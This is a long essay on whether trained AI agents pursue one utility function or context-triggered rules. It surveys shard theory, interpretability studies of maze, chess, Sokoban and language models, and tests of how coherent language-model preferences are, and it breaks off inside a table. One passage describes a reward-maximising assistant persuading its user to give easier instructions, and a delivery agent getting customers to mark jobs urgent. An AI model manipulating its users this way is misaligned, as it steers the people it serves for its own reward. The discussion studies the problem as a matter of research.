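A defender can reply that the coherence argument only requires the agent's choices to fit a utility function, whether the agent has that function or only its designer does. The difference still matters when conditions change. Suppose the firm's designer gave the agent the quick rule but not the slow one when waiting cost 5p a second, and waiting now costs 2p. The designer's utility function now favours the slow rule, but the agent still uses the quick one. An agent that had the function itself and knew the new cost would switch. The designer's goals explain why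 the first agent has the quick rule, but anyone who predicted its behaviour from those goals would be wrong. Whether training gives an AI agent the objective it was trained on is a separate, empirical question.

The reply also assumes that the selection process finds the best program. Langlois's account of Heiner's condition requires only that agents with unreliable options tend to do worse than their rivals. Selection of this kind removes bad repertoires but may leave many different ones that are good enough, and these needn't all fit the same utility function, or any utility function at all.

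### How people learn which strategy to use

If an agent has both rules, it needs a selector that identifies when each is suitable. Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, tested how people learn to do this. They taught 100 people two ways to sort a list of numbers, cocktail sort and merge sort. Cocktail sort goes back and forth along the list, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. It is quick for lists that are short or nearly sorted, but very slow for long lists in nearly reverse order. Merge sort puts small groups in order and then merges them, and takes about the same time whatever order the list starts in.

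The participants practised on 11 lists of up to 32 numbers, using the method the experimenters told them to use. They then saw 18 new lists, some with as many as 64 numbers, and said how they would sort each one. They knew they would have to sort one of the lists by the method they had picked. They chose merge sort for:

- 82 per cent of the long lists in nearly reverse order, where it was the faster method;
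- 30 per cent of the long lists that were nearly sorted, where it was slower;
- 27 per cent of the short lists that were nearly sorted, where it was also slower.

83 per cent of participants chose merge sort more often where it was faster than where it was slower. Theories in which people learn only which method works best on average failed to predict this, because cocktail sort had been faster on most of the practice lists. Lieder and Griffiths's model predicted that 70.5 per cent would choose sensibly. It uses features of each problem, such as the length of the list, to predict how well each strategy will do and how long it will take. *Algorithm selection by rational metareasoning as a model of human strategy selection* (Lieder, Plunkett and colleagues, 2014) used the same approach to choose between sorting algorithms for a computer, and it did better than existing methods.

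The model gives the defender some support, because its selector picks the strategy with the highest predicted reward minus a penalty for time. But this experiment doesn't show that people have a utility function that covers different goods. Both methods always sorted the list correctly, so the participants only had to save time and never had to decide how much time a more accurate answer was worth.

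An older experiment by John Payne and colleagues did involve such a trade-off. People chose between gambles, and used quicker rules when they had only 15 seconds or when one outcome was much more likely than the rest. The model reproduced this pattern. But when Lieder and Griffiths had it choose strategies by a criterion other than reward minus cost, it still adapted its choices to the problem. So we can't infer exactly what people were maximising, if anything, from how they switched strategies.

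The selector can be a learned rule. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that a small neural network for each strategy could predict its value in a fraction of a second, and another network could pick the strategy with the highest prediction. Someone could also learn a direct association, such as using merge sort for long lists in reverse order, without predicting any values. The two selectors might behave identically on familiar lists. If merge sort suddenly became slower, the first could lower its prediction of merge sort's value for every kind of list after a few attempts, while the second might have to relearn each association.

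### The cost of weighing costs

The slow route-finding rule earns £1 more than the quick one on average. Suppose it earns £5 more on one job in five and nothing extra on the others. Waiting costs 5p a second. A selector that identified those jobs instantly and without error would raise the firm's average return from £8.95 to £9.65.

If the agent instead has to analyse each job to find out which rule suits it, the analysis is worthwhile only if it takes less than 14 seconds, because 14 seconds cost the whole 70p. The agent could first estimate whether the analysis is worthwhile, but that also takes time, as does deciding whether to make the estimate. This regress can arise in any theory in which agents choose how to think by weighing costs and benefits. Lieder and Griffiths say that researchers turned to simpler theories of how people select strategies partly because of this regress and partly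 because a full analysis would usually take longer than the most accurate strategy.

A selector that needs little computation ends the regress. If the difficult jobs are the ones with more than ten stops, the agent can count the stops and choose a rule without asking whether counting is worth the effort. Russell and Subramanian end the regress by having the designer choose the whole program, including the selector, in advance. They point out that finding the best way to think about a decision is often harder than the decision itself, and that it makes more sense to optimise a program that will face many decisions. But the designer's time is also limited, so the designer has to stop searching for a better program without having proved that this is the best time to stop. Savage was therefore right to expect trouble from a theory that takes the effort of thinking into account.

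The regress undermines the claim that a rule-using agent must be calculating expected utility at a higher level, because every agent uses some method that it didn't choose by calculation. But it doesn't refute the coherence argument, since an agent's choices can fit a utility function that nobody has calculated.

### Optimal programs that break the axioms

Even if the selection process finds the best program, the program's choices may not fit a utility function over the options. Suppose the van can always take the main road, worth £9, without comparing routes. Each route the agent compares takes 4 seconds, which costs 20p. With two routes, the better one is usually worth £10, which leaves £9.60 after the cost of comparing them. With twenty, the best is usually worth £12, but comparing them costs £4 and leaves £8. The best program therefore compares routes when the list is short and takes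 the main road when it is long.

Such an agent might choose a back road over the main road when those are the only two options, but choose the main road from a list of twenty routes that includes both. No ranking of routes fits both choices. We could restore a utility function by treating "the main road now" and "the back road after 80 seconds of computing" as the outcomes, but an observer who saw only the lists and the chosen routes couldn't infer that function. The agent can also be exploited in a new way. Someone who owns a café on the main road could add eighteen useless routes to the short list so that the agent chooses the main road, and the firm would lose 60p a trip.

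Lieder and Griffiths describe a similar result from economics, in which adding an option to a menu can make a person who uses limited attention optimally *more* likely to choose one of the existing options. Any model that gives each option a fixed chance of beating each rival, whatever else is available, would have trouble explaining this.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that it is not always resource-rational to maximise expected utility. It relies partly on a result by Modibo Camara (2022) about how hard it is to compute consistent choices. As the problem gets larger, the time needed grows at a manageable rate for some simple kinds of utility function, but not for many others. Suppose a courier must choose which of 30 optional stops to make. If the value of the day is the sum of the values of the stops, the courier can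 decide about each stop separately. But if the value of every stop depends on which others are included, there are more than a billion combinations to consider.

An agent whose utility function is hard to maximise can approximate the best choice and sometimes violate the axioms, or it can obey the axioms by maximising something simpler and perhaps do badly by its original standard. For example, a courier who always makes the stops nearest the depot is consistent but may miss the valuable ones. Checking for consistency can also take a lot of computation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* cites a calculation by the philosopher Christopher Cherniak in which 140 independent beliefs give about 1.4 × 10⁴² combinations to check, which would take a very fast supercomputer 20 billion years.

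The claim by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues is consistent with the definition of resource rationality as maximisation, because a resource-rational agent maximises the value of a way of choosing, minus its costs. The defender can therefore be right that the agent maximises at that level but wrong that its individual choices satisfy the axioms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow that the difficulty could disappear if future AI systems had enough computing power to solve all the relevant problems. But a faster machine may still not have enough, because it may also face larger problems.

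### A utility function for the selector

Giving an AI agent one utility function for all its contexts can also create a motive to change the context it is in. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider an assistant whose reward R(s, c) depends on the state of the world s and the context c, such as the user's current instruction. If the assistant maximises total reward over time, it has a single utility function, and it gains by getting into contexts with higher rewards. It might persuade its user to give it easier instructions. Similarly, a delivery agent that earned 10 points for each urgent job and 2 for each routine one would have a reason to persuade customers to mark every job "urgent".

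Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose giving such a system complete preferences within any fixed sequence of contexts, but none between different sequences. The delivery agent would then plan the day's routes as well as it could for the jobs it had, but have no preference for a day with more urgent jobs. This preferential gap is deliberate. They admit that it is unclear how to build it into systems at scale.

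*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) does propose that the agent compare mechanisms on one scale. It starts from contractualism, the view that people should settle conflicts by principles they would agree to under fair conditions. Working out what everyone would agree to is slow, so AI systems would have a toolbox of substitutes. A stored rule uses the fewest resources, and others, such as simulating a negotiation or holding a real one, use more. A town's ban on noise after 10 p.m., for instance, is usually a good substitute for an agreement, but not on New Year's Eve if every neighbour has agreed to a late party.

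In their formula, an agent picks the mechanism with the highest expected value of

product of everyone's gains − cost of the mechanism

Multiplying the gains favours arrangements that benefit everyone. Gains of 4 and 4 have a product of 16, while gains of 9 and 1 have a larger total but a product of only 9.

But the formula's result depends on the units of utility, which are arbitrary. Suppose a stored rule gives two people gains of 3 each and uses 1 unit of computation, while a simulated negotiation gives them 4 each and uses 9. The rule scores 8 (3 × 3 − 1) and the negotiation 7 (4 × 4 − 9). If we double the numbers for one person, which represents the same preferences, the rule scores 17 and the negotiation 23. The change of units reverses the choice of mechanism, although it wouldn't affect a ranking of arrangements by their products alone. Somebody therefore has to decide how to weigh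 people's gains against computation.

Levine and colleagues tested a simpler version on four language models, using 240 cases that an AI agent might face. In one, the agent must decide whether to open a protected file when it can't reach the file's owner to ask permission. Following the usual rule was the right answer in half the cases, while in the rest, breaking it would benefit everyone involved.

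When prompted to follow rules, the models used few tokens (the pieces of text a model produces) but were often wrong on the hard cases. When prompted to simulate a negotiation, they were right almost every time but used the most tokens. When prompted to choose between these methods, their results fell in between on both measures. The accuracy figures favour negotiation because Levine and colleagues set the correct answers by asking what would benefit everyone, which is exactly what the negotiation prompt told the models to look for.

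The third prompt told the models to consider how unusual the situation was and how much was at stake, not to calculate the formula, so the selector was another rule of thumb. Levine and colleagues suggest that future systems could be trained to select mechanisms through reinforcement learning that rewards both accuracy and efficiency. The developer would then have to decide how many extra tokens a correct answer is worth.

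## Do trained networks work by context-triggered rules?

The delivery agent's rules are easy to inspect because somebody wrote them. Instead of writing rules for a neural network, developers adjust millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the network scores well in training. They then have to look inside it to find out how it works. Training might produce a single goal and a way of searching for actions that serve it. It might instead produce a repertoire of rules that make different trade-offs, even if nobody intended that.

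### Shard theory

*Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022), a series of online essays, gives the best-known argument that training produces repertoires. A shard is an influence on decisions that is active only in certain contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by CHAI, the research centre where Turner worked, explains how one might form. Someone sees a friend smile, and the brain's reward system responds. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led up to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. After many such events, the person has a friendship shard, which inclines them towards plans that involve friends whenever friends are around or come to mind.

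Other rewards build other shards. When several are active at once, each supports the kind of plan that used to lead to its reward, which is compared to bidding in shard theory. The learning process resembles Holland's bucket brigade, which also strengthens whatever came before a reward. But a shard can do more than trigger a fixed response. The friendship shard might lead someone to plan a whole weekend, so it works like a goal that is only sometimes active.

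"Reward is not the optimization target" argues that reward strengthens whatever computation preceded it, which need not give the agent the goal of getting reward, or any single goal. Suppose the courier firm trains a network with a reward for each parcel that arrives on time, and every urgent parcel in training happens to go to the hospital. The network could learn to take every parcel to its address, or it could learn to drive to the hospital if the job sheet is marked "urgent" and read the address otherwise. Both policies earn the same reward until someone sends an urgent parcel to a school.

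The blog post *Contra “Strong Coherence”* (DragonGod, 2023) extended the idea from reinforcement to any process that selects systems for performance. It defines an agent as strongly coherent if its decisions approximately maximise the expected value of one fixed utility function over states of the world. DragonGod thinks that animals aren't strongly coherent and that deep learning is unlikely to produce systems that are. The post proposes that intelligent systems are instead "executing computations/cognition that historically correlated with higher performance". DragonGod calls this low-confidence speculation, and the main evidence comes from animals, including humans. For example, friendship and play helped our ancestors to reproduce, but people value them for their own sake.

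The proposal is about where a computation came from and doesn't specify what the computation does. Searching through possible plans could easily correlate with high performance, and so could a habit of checking for wasted money. Training could strengthen either, and the result might look very like a utility maximiser. DragonGod therefore asked for studies of what goes on inside capable agents.

### An agent with two targets

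*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) is a small study of this kind. It examines a network with 3.5 million weights that Langosco and colleagues had trained by reinforcement learning to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese could be anywhere, the agent went to it in some mazes, to the top right corner instead in others, and occasionally to neither.

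Mini and colleagues took about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner. They predicted its choice from three measurements: the cheese's distance from the corner, its distance from the decision square in steps, and its straight-line distance from that square. The predictions were right 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing "cheese". So the choice depends on the context, although these measurements don't fully predict it.

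Being closer to the cheese in a straight line made the agent more likely to go for it, even after controlling for the number of steps needed to reach it. This applied even to cheese just behind a wall, which may take a long walk to reach. The behaviour looks like a rule triggered by seeing cheese nearby.

Mini and colleagues also looked inside the network. About halfway through, it computes 128 grids of numbers, known as channels, and in 11 of them the high values mark the position of the cheese. They replaced the numbers in these 11 channels with those the network computes for another maze. The agent's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

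The researchers could often send the agent to a chosen part of the maze by setting just one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage, in one channel, to a high value. This worked less well the further the new target was from the route to the top right corner. The change altered where the agent "saw" cheese but left its tendency to head for the corner in place, as we would expect if the two targets depend on partly separate machinery. The behavioural results were mostly similar in more than a dozen networks trained with other cheese positions, but all the networks were small and played one game.

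### Many rules for one answer

A network can also use many rules to reach one target. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how four language models answer questions such as "226 − 68 =". It found that they neither apply a general method, like the column subtraction that children learn, nor recall memorised answers.

Nikankin and colleagues mainly used activation patching. They ran a model on one sum, replaced the output of one component with its output from a different sum, and measured how far the model's answer moved. In Meta's Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, roughly 1.5 per cent of the neurons in those layers, did most of the computation for each operation. The researchers could match 91 per cent of these neurons to a simple pattern. For example, one neuron is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180,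 and it raises the scores of numbers in that range.

Such neurons can together produce an exact answer. Suppose one adds a point to every number from 150 to 180, another to every number from 140 to 160, and a third to every number that ends in 8. Only 158 gets three points, so the model correctly answers 158 without borrowing a ten. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

To check this, they switched off all the neurons for one pattern. Accuracy on sums that fitted the pattern fell by an average of 29 points from 95 per cent. It didn't fall to zero, partly because other rules also supported the right answer. They also tested saved versions of another model, Pythia-6.9B, from different stages of training. At every stage they tested, switching off the 25 neurons per layer that best matched a sum's patterns brought accuracy close to zero. The heuristics therefore don't seem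 to have replaced an earlier, more general method.

The sums the model got wrong had slightly more matching neurons on average than the ones it got right, but those neurons gave less total support to the correct answer. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the patterns themselves and that models which read numbers one digit at a time might work differently. Their prompts also left no room for working before the answer.

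The arithmetic result is good evidence for a repertoire, but not for one that conflicts with a utility function. The neurons add to the scores of possible answers, and the model picks the answer with the highest total. As with the delivery agent's routes, adding fixed scores produces a single ranking, whereas counting votes may not. The neurons also all contribute to the same goal, a correct answer. The result is therefore about an agent's methods, while the maze result is about its goals, and only a repertoire of goals could make the agent give up different amounts for the same thing.

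### Looking ahead in chess and Sokoban

Other networks do search for good actions. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess engine. The engine normally combines a network with a separate program that searches through possible moves. They studied the network without this program. On its own, the network takes in a position once and immediately outputs a move.

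The study used about 22,500 chess puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version of it didn't. In one, White gives up a knight, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate. If the network looks ahead, the square where the rook will land should affect its choice of the knight move. To test this across the puzzles, the study replaced the network's internal numbers for the square of White's second move with those from a slightly altered position. This typically had an effect equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct first move from 50 to 13 per cent. The effect was far smaller for other squares, apart from the altered square and the one where the first move lands. A simple classifier, or probe, could also predict White's second move from the network's internal numbers with 92 per cent accuracy.

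Jenner and colleagues did not claim that the network looks ahead in every position. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that it can process positions up to seven moves ahead and consider more than one line of play, but that its look-ahead varies greatly with the position. Look-ahead may itself be triggered by context.

The evidence is more complete for Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one bad push can make the level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game from rewards, without a built-in model of what its actions do. They counted its behaviour as planning only if the agent formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

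Probes could read from the network, square by square, which way the agent would later push a box. When the agent had to wait five steps before its first move, its internal plan became more accurate. In levels with a short route and a long one, the researchers then altered the plan so that the network represented the agent as never using the short route. When they changed the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8 per cent of attempts and pushed a box the long way in 80.6 per cent, compared with 27.8 and 4.1 per cent for random changes of similar size.

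Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of how such a network plans. It stores future moves in particular channels, and small filters extend the paths formed by these moves forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. If a path runs into an obstacle, a negative value spreads back along it and erases the last few steps, which lets another path replace it.

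Each filter does something very simple, such as marking the next square along from where a box will be. The network plans by means of rules, so finding rules inside an agent doesn't show that it has no plan. But these studies don't settle whether trained agents put all their goals on one scale, because Sokoban rewards only one kind of success.

### When a rule overrides the search

The chess network shows what can happen when look-ahead and a learned rule disagree. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found a way to read off the move the network would choose if it stopped at any of its 15 layers. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first in a middle layer, but the network played a different one. They found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved puzzles that passed the same filters.

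Look-ahead still worked in the forgotten puzzles, where future moves were present in the network and affected its output much as in the puzzles it solved. But 87.3 per cent of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3 per cent of cases the network played a quiet move instead. Its later layers shifted towards safe play. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted one layer to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same adjustment solved 519 that it had failed without it, and failed 129 that it had solved.

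Sandmann and colleagues tested whether the network was doing what its training rewarded by running the search that produces its training targets on the forgotten puzzles. On average, the target put 93.1 per cent of its weight on the correct move, so training on these puzzles would have favoured that move. These positions had most likely never come up in training, so the preference for safety probably helped in ordinary games and then carried over to positions where it did harm. This resembles DragonGod's description of systems that run whatever went with high performance in the past. It also limits what we can conclude from the earlier result of Jenner and colleagues, because a network that has look-ahead may not act on it.

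A second output of the network estimates the chance of winning. In 97 per cent of forgotten puzzles, this estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose. Producing these estimates requires running the network again on each new position, which doesn't happen when it picks a move in one pass, so the mismatch need not mean that it chose a move it had already rated as worse. The full engine does compare later positions, and it finds the forgotten moves if it has enough time to search. The network could therefore still have a single objective, winning, and pursue it with a rule of thumb that sometimes fails.

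### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a case in which a language model plans beyond the next word, even though it produces text one piece at a time. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, a line of verse about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model's next line ended in "starving rabbit". A representation of "rabbit" was already active before the model began that line, and changing this representation altered both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

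Later work suggests this is far from universal. According to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), Google's much smaller Gemma-2-2B completes the same task by improvising. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) tested Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion weights. They counted a model as planning only if its representation of a later word caused it both to produce that word and to choose earlier words that lead up to it.

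The largest of these models passed an easy version of the test. Given the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", it produced "an" because it already represented "accountant". The smallest models always produced "a".

Even the largest model usually wrote rhyming couplets by a simpler method, which is a clear example of a context-triggered rule. As it approached the end of the second line, features that mark the end of a line of verse became active and directed its attention back to the end of the first line, from which it copied the rhyming sound. Hanna and Ameisen could make the larger models switch to a new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, but the words leading up to it didn't prepare for the new rhyme any better than the original words had. They conclude that these models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with common tasks, and don't have one planning mechanism that they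 use everywhere.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied three families of models with up to 70 billion weights. In the largest model of each family, a probe could find information about the coming rhyme at the line break. But when they patched in information about a different rhyme at that point, only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme often (up to 63 per cent of the time). The others relied throughout on the last word of the first line. A probe can therefore find what looks like a plan in a model that doesn't use it. Size doesn't explain the difference, since Gemma-3-27B is smaller than the 70-billion-weight Llama model, which didn't use the information.

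### One objective or several?

The maze agent's choices could in principle come from one utility function. Suppose an agent values cheese at 10 and the corner at 6, and halves each value for every five steps it has to walk. If the cheese is ten steps away and the corner five, the cheese is worth 2.5 and the corner 3, so the agent goes to the corner. If the cheese is also five steps away, it is worth 5 and the agent goes to the cheese. This agent switches targets with the context while maximising one fixed utility function.

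The straight-line distance is a problem for this explanation because it ignores the walls that the agent has to walk around. A defender can reply that the agent wants the shortest walk but judges distances badly. We could test this by letting it choose between two routes to the same piece of cheese. If it makes the same mistake there, it probably does judge distances badly. If it reliably takes the shorter route, straight-line closeness is more likely to be a trigger for going after cheese at all.

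Ordinary performance tests can't easily show whether a network follows context-triggered rules or optimises a single objective. Reward weakens rules that do badly in common situations, so the surviving rules produce roughly the same behaviour there as optimising a single objective would. The differences show up in unusual situations, such as cheese in a new place or a puzzle that needs a sacrifice. But an imperfect optimiser also makes its worst mistakes in unusual situations, so mistakes there don't by themselves show that a network follows rules.

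The effect of extra computation provides some evidence about whether an agent pursues one objective or follows separate rules. If an agent has one objective and makes mistakes in pursuing it, more computation should bring its choices closer to that objective, as it did for the plans in Sokoban. If it has two rules with different aims, more computation within each rule could make the agent better at both aims without reconciling them. The chess engine's recovery of the forgotten moves is weaker evidence than it appears, because the external search program is built to look for wins.

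Changing one part of the network can be more informative. For example, we could raise the delivery agent's spending limit for urgent jobs and see whether it also pays more on routine ones. If it does, the two limits probably depend on a shared value for time; otherwise, they may be separate rules. Both contexts have to offer the same outcome, because different outcomes can have different prices.

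A reply in the comments on DragonGod's essay similarly argues that a language model trained only to predict text might count as very coherent, because its actions in one context don't undermine its actions in another. But the utility function that fits the model is only about its next output, so we couldn't use that function to infer which outcomes in the world the model prefers.

### Models that reason before they act

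Today's most capable models often write out long chains of reasoning before they act, whereas the studies of arithmetic and rhyme cover much shorter computations in older or smaller models. A model that can write down intermediate steps doesn't have to get a subtraction right in a single pass through the network, and it can compare plans in words even if no single pass compares them.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning may also push these models towards more planning, but they didn't test this. In ordinary training on text, a model that picks the wrong article before "accountant" still gets the correct article as input for the next word. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from the results of its own output, so it has to continue from its mistakes.

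Sandmann and colleagues compare a reasoning model to the full chess engine. The network suggests steps, a search explores different chains of reasoning, and training then builds the successful chains back into the network. If the comparison is right, a learned habit could steer a model away from a good solution and delay finding it, even when part of the network has already computed that solution. They say it is unknown whether this happens in areas such as mathematical reasoning.

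Researchers' tools are also better suited to explaining single words than broader behaviour. Anthropic says that its method reveals only part of what happens inside a model. Researchers can trace why a model wrote "an" because they have one word to start from. A goal that influences a long task may never produce a single word that reveals it. Hanna and Ameisen note that researchers have done little to trace the causes of broader actions, such as refusing a request.

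Long reasoning doesn't guarantee a single objective either. A model could reason carefully in two sessions and still put different prices on the same hour, because its written reasoning might justify each price without mentioning the other. None of these studies shows whether a frontier model would use the same internal value for time in both sessions, although researchers can at least compare the prices it would pay.

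## Do language models choose as if they had one utility function?

Researchers can study how a model trades off outcomes without looking inside it. They can describe pairs of outcomes, ask the model to choose from each pair, and check whether one utility function fits a large number of its answers. These experiments directly test the coherence argument's conclusion, because that conclusion is only a prediction about an agent's choices.

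### One score per outcome

The standard method works as follows.

1. Describe two outcomes to the model and make it pick one. Repeat this for many pairs, in both orders.
2. Give each outcome a score, and adjust the scores until they fit the choices as well as possible.
3. Use the scores to predict choices that played no part in the fitting, known as held-out choices.

The second step needs a formula that turns scores into chances. In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of picking outcome i over outcome j is

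e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ)

where θᵢ and θⱼ are their scores. An outcome with a score of 1 beats one with a score of 0 about 73 per cent of the time, and an outcome with a score of 2 beats it 88 per cent of the time. An agent can therefore contradict itself now and then and still count as having one ranking, with random errors on top.

Much of the recent work responds to *Utility Engineering* (2025), in which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested models on 510 outcomes in 30 categories. According to *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026), Mazeika's team found that the models' choices were transitive, stable when repeated and well described by a utility function, and that larger models were more coherent. Some of the models' preferences were ones no developer had intended, such as valuing people of some nationalities more than others. This is the most direct support for the coherence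 argument from existing AI systems, since nobody had set out to give them a utility function.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the exercise with seven newer models. The outcomes were government policies and numbers of lives saved, with the lives grouped by religion or nationality for people and by species for animals. The fitted scores predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9 per cent for every model and kind of outcome.

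But all the questions in such a test have the same form. Suppose we gave the delivery agent a thousand tolls to accept or refuse, all on urgent jobs. A single price of £20 an hour would predict every held-out choice, and we would not discover the agent's second rule. We would expect a good fit within one context from an agent with a single utility function, but also from an agent with a repertoire that uses the same rule throughout the test.

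### Steady tastes in investments

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investment portfolios. The prompt gave each portfolio's expected return and its standard deviation, which measures how widely the return varies. The models had to answer with a single letter, so they couldn't reason first.

If a model preferred A to B and B to C, it nearly always preferred A to C as well. The figure was 85.7 per cent for Claude 4.5 Haiku and between 95.7 and 100 per cent for the other eleven. Every model also preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk whenever one was available. A simple utility function described their choices fairly well:

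utility = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

Here μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures the dislike of risk. The estimates of β ranged from about 0.003 to 0.011. Suppose a model must choose between a portfolio with a return of 5 per cent and a standard deviation of 10, and another with a return of 12 per cent and a standard deviation of 30. With a β of 0.003, their utilities are about 4.6 and 8.9, so the model chooses the riskier one. With a β of 0.011, they are about 3.6 and 0.5, so it chooses the safer one.

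These results average over the two orders in which the options can appear. When the two portfolios were identical, nine of the twelve models put over 95 per cent of their probability, on average, on one of the two positions. This does no harm when the portfolios are the same. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others also changed the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. The effect was strongest in Google's Gemma 4 31B, whose score on this test corresponds to a fifteenfold change in the odds. Buchanan and Foster say that such changes rarely affect which portfolio a model prefers, unless it is nearly indifferent between them.

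### More of the same thing

Suppose a model would rather see a town do a modest clean-up of its river than build a library. It should still choose the clean-up over the library if the clean-up is more thorough. If it switches to the library, and also prefers a thorough clean-up to a modest one, its preferences form a circle: library over thorough clean-up, thorough clean-up over modest clean-up, and modest clean-up over library.

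Ajayi and colleagues based a test on this idea. They took 100 of Mazeika's outcomes and used a language model to write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. The models under test then compared all seven versions with the same 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. A coherent model should never become less likely to pick an outcome as the outcome gets better. On average, only 59.5 per cent of the seven-version series showed no such drop. The models could identify the better versions, picking them 97.3 per cent of the time when comparing two versions directly.

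An agent with one ranking can also fail this strict test if it makes random errors. If its true chances of picking two neighbouring versions are 60 and 65 per cent, 20 trials of each will put them in the wrong order nearly a third of the time. Ajayi and colleagues say the models mostly gave near-unanimous answers, so random errors shouldn't explain most of the dips. They also found that a curve that never falls fitted the series closely on average. The models therefore respond to how good an outcome is, but with local exceptions.

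The results for models of different sizes conflict with Mazeika's claim about scale. The table shows the percentage of series without a dip for models that could answer either immediately or after reasoning.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
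| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 |

The largest version of GPT-5.4 was less coherent than the medium one, with or without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues note that developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size. Reasoning made five of the six models more coherent. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) likewise found that models that reason first satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms more often.

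Dips were most common for outcomes about personal freedom and religion, and least common for those about saving lives and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest the models may be reproducing disagreements in their training text. If so, a model might contain several consistent rankings.

### One ranking or several?

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this possibility on seven models with 7 to 35 billion weights. In each of four tasks, the models compared 50 items in pairs, judging which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which American city had more inhabitants, or which radioactive isotope had the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in four wordings and both orders.

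The first test uses a property called strong stochastic transitivity. If an agent picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it must pick A over C at least as often as the larger of those two figures. Suppose an agent picks A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time. If each item has a fixed score, A's lead over C is its lead over B plus B's lead over C, so the agent should pick A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. If the actual figure is 60 per cent, it falls short by 20 percentage points, even though the majority choices still rank A above B and B above C.

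Switching between rankings can cause such shortfalls. Suppose the delivery agent picks one of its rules for speed, cost and noise at random for each question, instead of following the majority. It will take route A over B two-thirds of the time and B over C two-thirds of the time, but A over C only one-third of the time.

Small samples also produce shortfalls by chance, so Chawla and colleagues needed to know how large these would be if there were only one ranking. Their null model, which represents this case, has three steps:

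1. Calculate each item's average win rate against all the others.
2. Find the curve that best predicts how often one item beats another from the difference between their average win rates. It may have any shape, but must never fall as the difference grows.
3. Generate 1,000 artificial sets of answers from this curve and measure their shortfalls.

The models' shortfalls were larger than the artificial ones in nearly every case. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B usually sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. The excess over the artificial shortfalls remained when the researchers held the wording and order fixed. It ranged from about 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas to 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on the cities.

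This rules out a single ranking with the same kind of random error for every item, but not a single ranking with larger errors for some items. Suppose A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 for A and B but 5 for C, which the agent finds hard to assess. With this one set of scores, the agent will pick A over B about 92 per cent of the time but A over C only about 65 per cent of the time.

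### Counting the rankings

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture model with up to five rankings. For each question, the language model in effect draws one ranking at random, with fixed chances. It then either tosses a coin or chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, using that ranking's scores. If the rankings' chances are π₁, π₂ and so on, the effective number of rankings is

exp(−Σ πₖ log πₖ)

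Two equally likely rankings give 2. If one has a chance of 90 per cent and the other 10 per cent, the result is about 1.4, because the agent rarely uses the second. The results were:

| Model | Car dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
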